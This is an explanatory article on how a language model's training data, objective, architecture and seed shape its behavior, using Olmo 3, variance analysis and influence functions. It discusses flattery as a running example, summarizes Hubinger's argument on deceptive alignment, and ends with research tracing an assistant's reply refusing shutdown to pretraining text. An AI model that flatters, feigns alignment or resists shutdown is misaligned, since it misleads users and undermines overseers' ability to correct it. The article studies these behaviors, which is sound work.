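# How much of an AI model's behavior comes from its data, objective, architecture and inductive bias

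## What could a model's behavior come from?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) coming next. The network is a long chain of arithmetic operations with several billion adjustable numbers, called weights. Before training, the weights are random, and so is the text the network produces. Training changes the weights in many small steps, after which the same network can hold a conversation, refuse to help with a burglary, or flatter the user.

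A model's behavior, such as refusing a request or flattering a user, comes from the combination of five things its developers choose, not from rules they program line by line. The *data* are the text, and later the examples and prompts, that the network trains on. The *objective* is the quantity that training pushes up or down, such as the error in predicting the next token or a score for how good an answer is. The *architecture* is the fixed structure of the network, meaning which weights exist and how information can pass between them. The *optimizer* is the rule for changing the weights in response to measured errors. The *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices of a training run, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the data. If a finished model flatters its users, any of these or some combination could be the cause, and whoever wants to remove the flattery has to work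 out which.

### One training step

A toy model must continue "The cat sat on the" with either "mat" or "sofa". It has a single weight, *w*, and gives "mat" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.5 when *w* = 0. The training text continues with "mat".

The *loss* measures how badly the prediction fits the example. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, here −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it is −0.5, so a small increase in *w* lowers the loss by half as much. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a step size, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 1, *w* moves from 0 to 0.5, the probability of "mat" rises to 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.474.

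In a real model, the same kind of step adjusts billions of weights at once to lower the average loss over a large batch of text. No step contains an instruction to be polite or honest. Any change in how the model responds to other text is a side effect of lowering the loss on that batch.

### From random weights to an assistant

Most developers publish little about their training data, so it helps to follow a model whose makers published nearly everything. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its data, code, weights and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through. In Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement the institute's term for this whole record is the "model flow". The technical details come from Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, who trained the model in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.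 The larger one became a "thinking" assistant, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, by this route:

| Stage | Amount | Data | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Web pages, scientific PDFs, code | Predict the next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, run twice | Selected web text; synthetic math, code and question-answer pairs; sample instructions and reasoning | Predict the next token |
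| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | Long documents mixed with midtraining data | Predict the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | About 2.25 million examples | Prompts with model-written reasoning and answers | Imitate the example response |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs | A stronger and a weaker response to the same prompt | Make the stronger response likelier relative to the weaker |
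| Reinforcement learning (RL) | About 105,000 prompts | Math, code, precise instructions, general chat | Raise the reward for the model's own responses |

The last three stages together make up post-training.

Olmo 3's architecture is a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which each position in the text draws on earlier positions through an operation called attention. In three of every four layers, attention covers only the most recent 4,096 tokens; in the rest, it covers the whole context. The design largely follows that of the previous generation, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The random seed determined the starting weights. The team raised the optimizer's learning rate over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006, then lowered it along a smooth curve to about a tenth of that. The 7-billion-parameter version, with batches of about 4 million tokens, went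 through roughly 1.4 million updates in pretraining alone.

Choosing the data involves a long series of decisions. About 76% of the pretraining mix was web text, 14% scientific PDFs and 7% code. To build it, Ettinger and colleagues discarded duplicates, scored the web pages for quality and repeated the best of them up to seven times. The quality score came from a small classifier, whose training examples of good text included chats between users and AI assistants. So a preference for assistant-like text entered during pretraining, long before anyone trained the model to be an assistant. To set the proportions between topics, the team trained many tiny models of 30 million weights on different mixtures and picked the mixture with the best predicted results on a set of benchmark tasks.

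A later training stage can undo part of what an earlier one did, even when nobody intends it. Before midtraining, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 on a group of math benchmarks. The team ran midtraining twice from the same checkpoint with different seeds, and the two runs scored 66.8 and 65.4. The team then averaged the two models' weights and kept the resulting model, which scored 69.7. The long-context stage that followed lowered the score to 61.4.

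In post-training, the text comes from different sources. Other companies' models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses that Olmo imitated in fine-tuning, so their habits were part of the data. The team filtered out passages that named other developers and included 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity. For preference tuning, the team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses. A large Qwen model wrote the preferred response in each pair, and a very small one wrote the rejected response. In reinforcement learning, Olmo itself writes several responses to each prompt. Programs check the math, the code and whether the response follows instructions, while another language model grades the chat. Training then makes the responses with above-average scores more probable.

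That last arrangement makes the five ingredients harder to separate. The developers supply the prompts, but the text the model learns from depends on what it already tends to write, and therefore on every earlier choice. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same prompts produced Olmo 3.1 Think, whose score on a test of following unfamiliar instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its safety score also rose, from 68.8 to 83.6, although the list of RL datasets has no category devoted to safety.

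### Outputs, capabilities and dispositions

A *disposition* is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across many inputs, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving. One flattering reply isn't enough to show a disposition, because the software around the network usually draws each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the network produces. The same prompt can therefore get a flattering answer one time and a curt one the next. Benchmark scores also vary for this reason. When Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each, scores on one chat benchmark had an average standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs of the same model. Showing a disposition requires sampling many responses to varied prompts and measuring how often the behavior occurs.

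A capability is something the model can do, given a suitable prompt or enough attempts. Suppose a model writes a good two-line answer whenever the user asks for two lines, and otherwise writes two pages. It is capable of brevity, but its disposition is to ramble. The difference matters because most published training experiments measure capabilities. A finding that some batch of data raised math scores is, by itself, little evidence about whether similar data would make a model more honest.

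### Why fitting the data leaves behavior open

Suppose a learner sees three points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line *y* = *x* fits them perfectly. So does the curve *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2), because the added term is zero at all three points. At *x* = 3 the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9, and the three points are not evidence for one over the other.

An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. (There is a formal argument that no learner can generalize without one.) It can come from the starting weights, the architecture or the optimizer. Suppose a learner has two weights, *a* and *c*, and predicts *ax* + *cx*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). Training will bring *a* to 1. But *c* has no effect on the loss at the three points, so its gradient is always zero and it stays where it started. At *x* = 3, the learner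 therefore answers 3 if the seed set *c* to 0, and 9 if the seed set it to 1. An architecture without the second term would allow only the straight line. An optimizer that also shrinks every weight a little at each step, as many do, would pull *c* toward zero from any start. A developer who cared about *x* = 3 could add a data point there, but longer formulas could then fit all four points and give different answers at *x* = 4.

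The comparison with language models is only approximate. Olmo 3 went through its pretraining mix roughly once, and its loss never came near zero, so unlike the curves, it does not fit its data exactly. Still, very many settings of its 32 billion weights would predict the corpus about equally well, and they could produce different text after a prompt unlike anything in the corpus.

### Ablations

The direct way to find out what an ingredient contributes is an *ablation*, in which researchers retrain the model with that ingredient removed or changed, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Ettinger and colleagues did this with the sample instructions and written-out reasoning in their midtraining data. The model averaged 48.8 on the base-model benchmarks after a run of 100 billion tokens without these data, and 50.7 after a run of equal length with them. Scores rose in every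 group of tasks, and most in math, from 43.1 to 48.7. Because both runs had the same number of tokens, other text replaced the data that were removed. Like most data ablations, the comparison therefore measures the effect of the data relative to their replacement.

The retraining is necessary because a trained network doesn't store each document separately. Every update starts from the weights left by all the earlier updates. In the toy model, *w* stood at 0.5 after the "mat" example. If a second example continues with "sofa", the gradient at that point is 0.62 and *w* drops to −0.12. Subtracting the 0.5 that the "mat" example added would give −0.62. But a model trained only on the "sofa" example would have started at *w* = 0, where the gradient is 0.5, and ended at −0.5. Subtraction therefore gives the wrong weight after only two examples, and Olmo 3 trained on trillions of tokens.

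An ablation also needs the right comparison. The Olmo team tried adding the special markers that separate turns in a chat to its midtraining instruction data, and the model's score on a test of grade-school arithmetic problems fell from 49.4 to 0. When the team kept the chat layout but wrote it in ordinary text, the score was 46.0. The markers had not appeared in pretraining, and the model trained on them began inserting them into its answers, where the scoring program could not parse them. The score of 0 therefore mainly reflected a new disposition to output the markers rather than a lost capability for arithmetic.

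Repeating a full training run for each such question is impractical. The full run for the first 32-billion-parameter thinking model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, at a cost the team estimates at $2.75 million, and 47 of those days went to the stages before post-training. The team usually tested a dataset with a short run on 10 billion tokens, half from the dataset and half from the web, and compared it with a run on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Outside researchers often work with families of small models. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a recent family of five models, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, along with checkpoints, for controlled study on modest hardware. How far a result from a small model or a short run carries over to a large one has to be checked in each case.

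### What should the developer change?

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 meant for quick everyday chat, gave much longer answers after preference tuning, which its developers did not want. This could have several causes. The pretraining corpus may have contained many long-winded pages. The fine-tuning examples may have been wordy, particularly since this version started from a checkpoint of the thinking model. Or the preference-tuning objective may favor longer answers regardless of what the preference pairs contain.

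Ettinger and colleagues found that the preferred responses in the preference pairs were markedly longer than the rejected ones. Large models write longer responses than small ones, and the language model that judged some of the pairs also favored longer answers. When the team removed chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens and trained again, answers became substantially shorter. Math scores fell at that stage, but after reinforcement learning the model with the length filter scored higher than the one without it. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team conjectures that shorter answers made better use of a limited response length.

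The filter solved the team's problem, but that doesn't show that the pairs were the main source of the wordiness or the only thing the team could have changed. A different objective on the same pairs might also have shortened the answers, and the same pairs might have had less effect on a model with different habits from pretraining. Developers trying to reduce flattery or deception face the same choice of what to change, but these behaviors are usually harder to measure than length, which can be counted in tokens.

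## Can the causes of a behavior be divided into shares?

The causes of a trained model's behavior usually can't be divided into percentage shares, although the causes of some other outcomes can. If a model flatters users, for example, its developer might want to know how much of the flattery comes from the data, the objective, and the architecture, optimizer and seed, in order to work on the largest share first. Biologists and philosophers worked out why such a division usually fails decades ago, while arguing about genes and upbringing.

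### Bricks and mortar

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the central argument in a 1974 essay, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin thought it equally absurd to split a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his environment.

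Training a language model combines its ingredients in a way that can't be divided into shares. In the toy model that learned to continue "The cat sat on the", the gradient was the slope of a loss (the objective), on an example (the data), for a formula with one weight (the architecture), at the weight's current value. Without any one of these there is no gradient, so no part of the gradient came from one ingredient alone.

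In 1988 the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished how much a cause contributed to an effect from how much difference it made. Suppose gravity alone would accelerate a particle by 6 units, and an electric force alone would accelerate it by 4 in the same direction. Together they accelerate it by 10. Removing the electric force lowers the acceleration by 4, which is also what that force contributed. The same test can't divide Jane's height between her genes and her environment. She wouldn't exist without genes or without any environment, so removing either one takes away her whole height. The two differences add up to twice her height, so they can't be its two parts. We can still ask how much taller Jane is than she would have been on a particular poorer diet.

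A cause can also do all the work and make no difference. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, retells a story of Sober's in which Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson also has a revolver and would have fired if Holmes had not. Sober concluded that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways. Northcott disagrees, and thinks one definition covers the particle, the plant and the shooting. In the notation of Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, the strength of a cause is

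E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the cause as it was, C₀ is a stated alternative and W is the background, which stays fixed. Compared with nobody shooting, Holmes's shot has strength 1. Compared with Watson shooting, it has strength 0. On this view there is nothing mysterious about Jane either, but her genes have no single strength, because the number depends on which other genes we compare them with and in which environment.

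### Four models and their flattery rates

Suppose a developer trains four models that differ only in their data and their objective. Data B contain many conversations in which an assistant praises the user, and data A do not. Objective Y rewards answers that users rate highly, and objective X does not. The developer then measures how often each model flatters. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Objective X | Objective Y |
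|---|---|---|
| Data A | 10% | 10% |
| Data B | 10% | 70% |

The model with B and Y flatters 60 points more often than the model with A and X. The whole excess disappears if the developer either replaces B with A and keeps Y, or keeps B and replaces Y with X. Each change removes 60 points, so the two effects add up to 120 points, twice the excess. In Northcott's terms, the strength of data B relative to A is 60 when the background is Y and 0 when it is X.

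The usual way around this difficulty is the *analysis of variance*, which gives up on explaining a single case and deals with differences within a population. Lewontin writes an individual's deviation from the population mean as a sum of four terms. For the models, they are

deviation = data effect + objective effect + interaction + remainder.

The data effect is the average for all models with the same data, minus the overall mean. The objective effect is calculated the same way for models with the same objective. The *interaction* is the part of a particular combination's result that the overall mean and these two effects don't explain. The remainder covers chance and measurement error, which the example leaves out.

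Suppose the population has equal numbers of all four models, so the mean rate is 25%. Models with data A average 10% and models with data B average 40%, which gives data effects of −15 and +15 percentage points. The objective effects are also −15 and +15.

| Model | Deviation | Data effect | Objective effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with X | −15 | −15 | −15 | +15 |
| A with Y | −15 | −15 | +15 | −15 |
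| B with X | −15 | +15 | −15 | −15 |
| B with Y | +45 | +15 | +15 | +15 |
| Variance | 675 | 225 | 225 | 225 |

The variance in the last row is the average of the squared numbers above it. Data, objective and interaction each account for 225 of the total 675, so each has a *variance share* of one third.

Now suppose 90% of training runs use objective Y, while half the runs with each objective still use data B. The average for data A is still 10%. The average for data B is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64%, so the overall mean is 37%. The data effects are now −27 and +27, with a variance of 729. Models with X average 10% and models with Y average 40%, so the objective effects are −27 for a tenth of the models and +3 for the rest. Their variance is 0.1 × 729 + 0.9 × 9 = 81. The total variance is 891, which leaves 81 for the interaction. The data's share is therefore 82%, and the objective and the interaction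 account for 9% each.

Models trained with each of the four combinations flatter exactly as often as before. Only the proportion of runs using each combination has changed. If 90% of runs instead used data B and developers split evenly between the objectives, the objective would account for the 82%.

This is why Lewontin called the analysis of variance a local analysis. He wanted geneticists to study the *norm of reaction*, the full table or graph of the outcome for each genotype in each environment. The first flattery table is a norm of reaction for models. As a real example, Lewontin plotted the survival of fruit fly larvae with different versions of one chromosome at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so a version that did well at one temperature could do poorly at another. Little of this would be visible in a population that lived mostly at one temperature.

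### Why a large share is a poor guide to what to change

If every developer used objective Y, the data would account for 100% of the variance in flattery. Switching to X would still remove the whole excess, so it would be a mistake to conclude that only better data can help. Lewontin warned against the same mistake about *heritability*, the share of a trait's variance that goes with genetic differences. He pointed out that a trait can have a heritability of 1 in some population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why inborn errors of metabolism can be treated.

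The objective's share of one third also can't be read as the fraction of the variance that would vanish if everyone used the same objective. Lewontin found a version of this misreading in the work of the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued that IQ was highly heritable. In the population with equal numbers of all four models, the total variance is 675. If all developers adopt Y, half the models flatter 10% of the time and half 70%, and the variance rises to 900. If they all adopt X, it falls to zero.

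Lewontin allowed an exception for cases where the effects add, so that switching from A to B raises flattery by the same amount whatever the objective. The switch then has the same effect in every population, but the shares can still differ between populations, because a factor that hardly varies can't produce much variance.

Even in the additive case, the factor with the larger share of the variance may not be the best one to change. Northcott gives an invented example of a farm that uses three fertilizers and three plant breeds in equal proportions, with no interaction between them. Average plant height is 80, 50 or 20 units depending on the fertilizer, but only 55, 50 or 45 depending on the breed, so fertilizer accounts for about 97% of the variance. Suppose the farmer's budget allows either a small increase in the use of the best fertilizer, from a third of the plants to 40%, or a complete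 switch to the best breed. The fertilizer would raise average height by 3 units and the breed by 5, so the farmer should choose the breed. If the same money would instead bring the best fertilizer to half the plants or the best breed to two thirds of them, the gains would be 7.5 and 2.5, and the farmer should choose the fertilizer, even though the variance shares haven't changed. Similarly, a developer who can replace a whole dataset but only slightly adjust the reward may change a model's behavior more by replacing the data, even if the reward accounts for more of the variance.

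### The Shapley split

The Shapley value gives shares for a single model, whatever other developers are doing. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint enterprise among its members. Applied here, the method starts from the model with A and X, switches the factors one at a time until it reaches B and Y, and credits each factor with the change that follows its switch. If the data are switched first, flattery stays at 10% and then jumps to 70% when the objective changes, so the data get 0 points and the objective gets 60. If the objective is switched first, the data get 60 and the objective gets 0. Each factor's Shapley value is its average over both orders, which is 30 points.

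The two numbers add up to the excess by design, but how the excess is split between them depends on several choices. The method treats every order as equally relevant. If B is a pretraining corpus and Y is an objective from a later stage, someone could reasonably count only the historical order, and would then attribute all 60 points to Y. The split also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the model with A and Y, the whole excess is attributed to the data, because nothing else differs.

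The shares also depend on how finely we divide the factors. Suppose objective Y has two parts, a scoring rule and a long training run, and flattery rises only when both are combined with data B. If we count the scoring rule, the training run and the data as three separate factors, each gets 20 points, so the data's share falls from 30 to 20 just because we described the objective in more detail.

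A different problem shows up if we change the flattery table so that either B or Y is enough:

| | Objective X | Objective Y |
|---|---|---|
| Data A | 10% | 70% |
| Data B | 70% | 70% |

The Shapley split is again 30 points each, since whichever factor is added first now gets all 60. With equal numbers of each model, the variance shares are again one third each. But in the first table the developer can fix the model with B and Y by changing either factor, while in this one changing only one factor achieves nothing, just as disarming Holmes would not have saved Moriarty. A developer who knew only the shares couldn't tell which situation they were in. Lewontin's complaint that the analysis of variance gives the same result for different causal arrangements also applies to the Shapley value.

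### Replies to Lewontin

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, most philosophers of biology accept Lewontin's conclusions. The most combative dissenter is Neven Sesardic, who defends heritability estimates and accuses their critics of accepting weak arguments too quickly. The disagreement is partly about how large interactions are in practice. If they are small, additive effects account for nearly all the variation and crossing lines are rare. The flattery example can't settle this for language models, because it was constructed to have a large interaction.

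Lewontin answered that a small interaction in one population is weak evidence of a small interaction in another, and the example supports this. If 99% of runs used Y, the interaction's share would be about 1%, and an analyst might well ignore it. But switching from Y to X would still remove the whole excess from the models trained on data B.

Other critics reply that norms of reaction are nearly impossible to obtain for complex human traits, since nobody can raise the same person in several environments. Lewontin conceded this. It is less of an obstacle for neural networks, which a developer can retrain from the same starting weights with one ingredient changed. The obstacle there is mostly money. Testing every combination of just two versions of each of the five ingredients would take 32 training runs. That would cost $88 million at the $2.75 million that the Olmo team estimated for one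 full run of its large thinking model.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, shares Lewontin's doubts about heritability but objects to his examples. One example, from a later book by Lewontin, has two inbred plant varieties growing in soils from four places. One variety does at least as well as the other in every soil, and Lewontin called the difference in their heights entirely genetic because both grew in the same soils. Taylor put invented heights on Lewontin's diagram, which gave differences of 1, 4, 1 and 0 units in the four soils. Because the difference varies with the soil, genes alone can't explain it.

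Taylor's larger objection is that Lewontin blurred the difference between an *effect*, in the statistical sense, and a measurable factor. Finding an effect of variety or location doesn't identify a gene or anything in the soil. Similarly, in the flattery example, a real corpus B would differ from A in topic, length and tone as well as in the amount of praise, and the 60 points reflect all of these differences together. To find out whether the praise is responsible, the developer has to change only the praise and train again. Lewontin's graphs make this step look easier than it is because they plot temperature, which varies along a single scale, and training corpora don't.

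Developers also tend to make certain choices together. Tall children are more likely to get basketball coaching, so a careless analyst can attribute the effects of the coaching to their genes. Similarly, suppose every developer who uses data A also uses objective X, and every developer who uses data B also uses objective Y. All the variance in flattery is then associated with both the data and the objective, and no statistical method can separate the two until someone trains a model with one of the missing combinations. Measured variance shares, such as those for sets of vision models, therefore depend on who built the models and which choices they made together.

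### A dispute about what matters "more"

AI researchers have had a version of this argument. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, considered models that behave well in training only so that they can pursue some other aim later. Such a model can look the same in training as one that has the intended aim, so Hubinger argued that inductive bias determines which of them training produces. He gave the example of a network that learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. The network could go by color or by shape, since both rules fit the training data, but the rules give different answers when the colors are swapped. Hubinger said that training always finds the color rule.

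Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, thought the phenomenon was "more about data". Turner's evidence was about texture, another feature that image networks tend to favor over shape. Developers commonly train these networks on random crops of photographs. A small crop of a cat still shows fur but often not its outline, so the network has to rely on texture. Turner said that networks reliably learn shape when the crops are more natural. Hubinger replied that he wasn't sure it was meaningful to say that either data or inductive bias matters more. If only one of the two is fixed, a system could learn almost any algorithm, a point related to the no-free-lunch theorems.

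Experiments support part of Turner's claim. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) found that the same architecture, ResNet-50, learned to classify by texture when trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and by shape when trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that changing the objective or the architecture had small, largely independent effects on the preference for texture, while changing how the training images were cropped and distorted had a much larger effect. But a ResNet-50 trained with gentler cropping, on only the centers of the photographs, still preferred texture. It chose the correct shape in just 25% of the cases where it chose either the correct shape or the correct texture.

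So "more about data" is a reasonable summary of these comparisons if it means that changing the images shifted the preference more than changing the architecture did. Inductive bias could still be important, because a bias that all the networks share accounts for none of the variance between them, even if they couldn't learn without it. Hubinger suggested that people and neural networks may share nearly all of their inductive biases, chiefly a preference for simple solutions.

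### Questions that have answers

A developer can still ask how much more a model flatters than it would have with a specified alternative to its data or objective. In the first flattery table, using data B instead of A, with Y fixed, raises flattery by 60 points. The Olmo team's test of its length filter was a real comparison of this kind. The result applies to that filter, at that stage of training, on that model, and doesn't show what percentage of the original wordiness came from the preference pairs.

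A variance share is also valid if one names the population. Suppose a company wants to choose a model from the population in which 90% of runs used Y, and can find out either the data or the objective of each model before testing it. It should find out the data, because predicting each model's flattery from the average for its data, rather than from the overall average, cuts the mean squared error by 82%. Using the average for its objective would cut the error by 9%. The company is choosing among models that already exist, so it doesn't matter that a different objective would have prevented the flattery.

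A developer planning the next model needs to know the effect of a specific change, which may not have been tried on any existing model. The plan has to specify what will replace any removed data, which training stages to rerun, and which other behaviors to measure. With Olmo's length filter, for example, a developer who measured only answer length would have missed the effect on math scores, and one who stopped after preference tuning would have got the sign of that effect wrong.

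## How can a behavior be traced to training examples?

The Olmo team could shorten its model's answers by removing data because the lengths of the paired responses were a good clue to which data to remove. For flattery or deception, there may be no such clue among millions of examples. *Training data attribution* is the search for the examples responsible for a behavior. An attribution method gives every training example a score that estimates how much it contributed to the behavior, which is usually represented by one or more *queries* (such as a prompt with a flattering reply).

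Most methods try to estimate the *leave-one-out effect*, which is the change in behavior when a developer removes one example and retrains the model. Because this effect compares the model with a stated alternative, it avoids the problems of dividing a behavior into shares. But measuring it directly for every example would take too much computing time. Repeating the nine days of post-training for Olmo 3's large thinking model once for each of its 2.25 million fine-tuning examples would take the same cluster about 55,000 years.

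Leave-one-out effects can also be misleading when two documents teach the same thing, because removing either one alone may change nothing. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note in *Bergson*, a paper about an open-source attribution library, that Shapley values would in principle solve this but require retraining on every possible subset of the data. The library's methods instead estimate the effect of leaving out each example and assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of those effects.

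### The influence function

An *influence function* estimates a leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can distort an estimate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) credits the idea to Frank Hampel's 1974 work. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to deep learning.

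We make an example slightly more or less important, instead of removing it, and calculate how the trained weights change. Training has found the weights θ̂ that minimize R(θ), the average loss of a model with weights θ over all *n* training examples. If we give one example z extra importance ε, training minimizes R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Since each example counts for 1/*n* of the average, removing z corresponds to ε = −1/*n*.

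The new minimum lies at θ̂ + Δ, and we want to find Δ. At a minimum the gradient, written ∇, is zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

If Δ is small, the gradient at the new weights is about equal to the gradient at the old weights plus the curvature times Δ. The gradient of R at the old weights was zero, because they were a minimum. That leaves

ε∇L(z, θ̂) + (H + εh)Δ ≈ 0,

where H is the curvature of the average loss and h is the curvature of the loss on z alone. Koh and Liang drop the term εhΔ, which multiplies two small quantities, and solve for the change in the weights:

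Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

To find the effect on a query, multiply each weight's change by the query loss's gradient for that weight, and add up the results.

The curvature H, known as the *Hessian*, is a table with one row and one column for every weight. Each entry is the rate at which the slope for one weight changes as another weight changes. The table describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum in any direction. Koh and Liang compare this to the "resistance" of the other training points. Removing one example hardly moves the weights in a direction that would make many other examples fit worse, because the loss rises steeply that way. The same pull moves the weights much further in a direction that affects few other examples. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, converts the pull of an example into a movement of the weights.

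### Four numbers and a query

Suppose a model has a single parameter, θ, and training fits it to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The loss on a number *x* is half the squared error, ½(θ − *x*)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the four numbers, so training gives θ = 4. The query is the number 2, and the model's loss on it is ½(4 − 2)² = 2.

To predict the effect of removing the 10, we need its gradient, which is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian, which is 1 because the slope of the average loss rises by 1 whenever θ rises by 1. With ε = −¼, the formula gives Δ ≈ −(−¼) × 1 × (−6) = −1.5, so it predicts that θ will fall from 4 to 2.5. Retraining without the 10 actually gives θ = 2, the mean of the remaining numbers. The gradient of the query loss is 4 − 2 = 2, so the predicted change in that loss is 2 × (−1.5) = −3. The true change is −2, which brings the loss to zero because the retrained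 model fits the query perfectly. A change of −3 would make the loss negative, which is impossible for a squared error.

| Number removed | θ by the formula | θ after retraining | Change in query loss by the formula | Change in query loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | +1 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | +0.5 | +0.72 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

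The error has two sources. The first is the term that Koh and Liang drop. H includes the resistance of all four numbers, even the one being removed. Without the 10, the resistance is ¾ instead of 1, and dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives −2, the correct change in θ. For the same reason, all four predicted changes in θ are three quarters of the true ones.

This error would be negligible with one parameter and a million examples, but it can be large when a model has many parameters, because a single example may then supply much of the loss's curvature in some directions. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effects of removing data when a model has roughly as many parameters as examples or more, even if the model is as simple as logistic regression.

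The formula's second error is to treat the query loss as a straight line with slope 2. The actual slope shrinks to zero as θ falls from 4 to 2, so the loss falls by less than the formula predicts. When we remove one of the other numbers, θ rises and the slope grows, so both errors make the predicted change too small.

Despite these errors, the formula ranks the four numbers correctly and shows how influence differs from similarity. The training set contains the query itself, but the number that helps most on the query is 1, because it lies farther from θ and pulls θ harder. Koh and Liang found that examples with a high training loss tend to have more influence for the same reason. A search for the training text most similar to a model's reply could therefore miss the text that contributed most.

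Adding the effects of separate removals introduces another error. Removing the value 1 raises θ by 1 and removing the value 2 raises it by 0.67, for a sum of 1.67, but removing both raises it by 2.5.

### What the formula means for a neural network

The derivation assumes that training ends at a unique minimum, with the loss curving upward in every direction. Language models don't satisfy this, because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and many settings of the weights fit the data about equally well. For the earlier learner with weights *a* and *c*, the loss is flat in the direction of *c*, so the Hessian has no inverse.

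The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Grosse and colleagues also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights and never has negative curvature.

With these repairs, the formula now estimates how the finished weights would move if we put slightly more emphasis on one example while penalizing any change in the weights or in the model's predictions on the training data. This is a small adjustment to a finished model, whereas a leave-one-out experiment retrains the model. Grosse and colleagues expect the formula to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

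### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out. They approximated the product of H⁻¹ and the query's gradient step by step, then compared the result with the gradient of every training example. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and Grosse and colleagues note that an accurate result often takes thousands of steps.

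The solution that takes the least compute is to ignore curvature. *Gradient similarity* methods take the dot product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient, or the cosine of the angle between them. The dot product estimates how much one small training step on the example would lower the query loss. The TracIn variant sums these dot products over several checkpoints, which requires computing one gradient for each training example at each checkpoint.

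Ignoring curvature means assuming that the loss curves equally in every direction, which can reverse the ranking of two training examples. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1), example P's is (2, 0) and example Q's is (0, 1). The dot products with the query are 2 for P and 1 for Q. If the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, dividing by the curvature gives P a score of 0.02 and Q a score of 1. P has the larger gradient but scores lower because the rest of the data strongly constrain the weight it affects.

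*K-FAC*, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, makes two assumptions that shrink the table needed to describe a network's curvature. The first is that layers don't interact. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the weight's input multiplied by the error signal at the output it feeds. The second assumption is that these inputs and error signals vary independently, so one table for the inputs and another for the outputs can describe the layer's curvature. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have 281 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 17 million each.

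*EK-FAC* keeps the main directions of curvature that K-FAC finds, then measures the curvature along each of them from the data. These tables are fitted once and reused for all later queries, but the method still needs the gradient of every training sequence it compares. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four processors, but each run scored only 512 training sequences, while a pretraining corpus has billions.

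Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was an AI assistant's reply refusing to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top-scoring training sequences shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top sequence came from a science fiction novel in which a crew is about to leave behind their ship's computer, Hal, and the second was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

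This evidence only suggests where the reply came from. The assistant that wrote the reply had been fine-tuned, but the influence calculation covered only a pretrained model and its pretraining data. The team could also search only a fraction of the corpus and used only some of the weights in each layer.

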